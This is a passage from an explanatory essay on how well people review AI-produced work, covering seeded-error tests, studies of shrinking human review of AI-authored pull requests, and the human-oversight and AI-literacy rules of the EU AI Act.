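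Phishing tests suggest that planted errors are better for measuring how well people catch errors than for teaching them to do it. An employer sends its staff fake scam emails, and those who click usually see a short lesson. Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and reported in 2022 that these lessons didn't make people more resistant to phishing and may have made them less so. In a 2025 study of more than 19,500 employees at a Californian health system, Grant Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

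Reviewers may learn more from seeded errors because looking for errors is their job, whereas people reading email are usually trying to do something else. But the results are a reason not to assume that testing alone makes people better. The organiser should also count false alarms, because reviewers who know about the planted errors might start flagging everything.

A seeded error that nobody catches could reach a client or a patient. The organiser needs a list of every seeded error and a final step that removes them all before the work is delivered. Reviewers should know in advance that errors will be seeded, because otherwise they could reasonably feel that their employer is trying to trick them.

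### When the work doubles

All of these methods take time, and AI can produce work much faster than people can check it. The clearest measurements come from software companies, where programmers propose changes as "pull requests" that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. Ten months later, the company had roughly reached this goal and labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

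The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
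| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many changes without a comment. An approval without a comment may mean that the change needed none, or that the reviewer didn't read it.

Despite this, the company accepted about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

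A team's acceptance rate is much weaker evidence of the quality of its reviews. A steady rate could mean that the changes were as good as before, or that reviewers let more bad ones through. Reversals are better evidence because they happen after someone has noticed a problem, but they depend on both how many changes are faulty and how many of those reviewers catch. If 10% of changes have a serious fault and reviewers catch 60% of those, 4% of all changes are faulty and get through. If AI tools lower the share of faulty changes to 6% but reviewers now catch only a third of them, 4% still get through. The reversal rate would stay the same even though reviewers had become much worse at finding faults.

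Neither measure includes undiscovered faults, such as security holes, or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. Automated reviewers may also have caught some of the faults that people used to catch. To find out how well its people and its automated reviewers were doing, the company would have to plant faults and count how many each group caught.

The company was unusual, with unlimited AI budgets and a public target, and other evidence on review is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributors, so a few very productive people may account for it. The lowest rate, under 30%, was for "fleet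 operators", who apparently run many AI agents at once. But people reviewed only about half of this group's pull requests even in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than those from humans, and suggests that reviewers were more engaged with them. Comments can be a poor measure of human attention, though. Bots wrote about half of the comments at the company He and colleagues studied.

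He and colleagues advise companies to plan reviewers' time as carefully as writers' time, and to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. The same advice would suit an office that produces AI-written reports. If reviewers can properly check 20 reports a week and the office produces 40, the manager will probably do better to choose 20 for them to check than to ask for a quick look at all 40. She could pick the ones where an error would do the most harm, plus a few at random to learn how often the others are wrong.

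### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act has two rules that bear on how organisations prepare people to review AI. Article 4 applies to organisations that develop AI systems or use them in their work. It used to require them to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 requires them only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. These measures are still mandatory, but AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that organisations don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026) describes the requirement as closer to a duty to make an effort than a duty to achieve a result.

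A company could therefore probably meet this duty with a course that didn't make anyone better at finding errors. There is little evidence that general courses help reviewers, so the company would do well to test its reviewers before and after the course.

Article 14 is more specific but applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring or medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding the system's limits, remaining aware of automation bias, and disregarding or overriding its output when needed. The amendment delayed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain sensitive areas, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

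Skitka's experiment suggests that awareness of automation bias helps a little, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many wrong outputs the overseers accept.

When an AI identifies somebody remotely, for example from their face, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under the law. The article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's conclusion. Hiding it would make it harder for the second person simply to agree.
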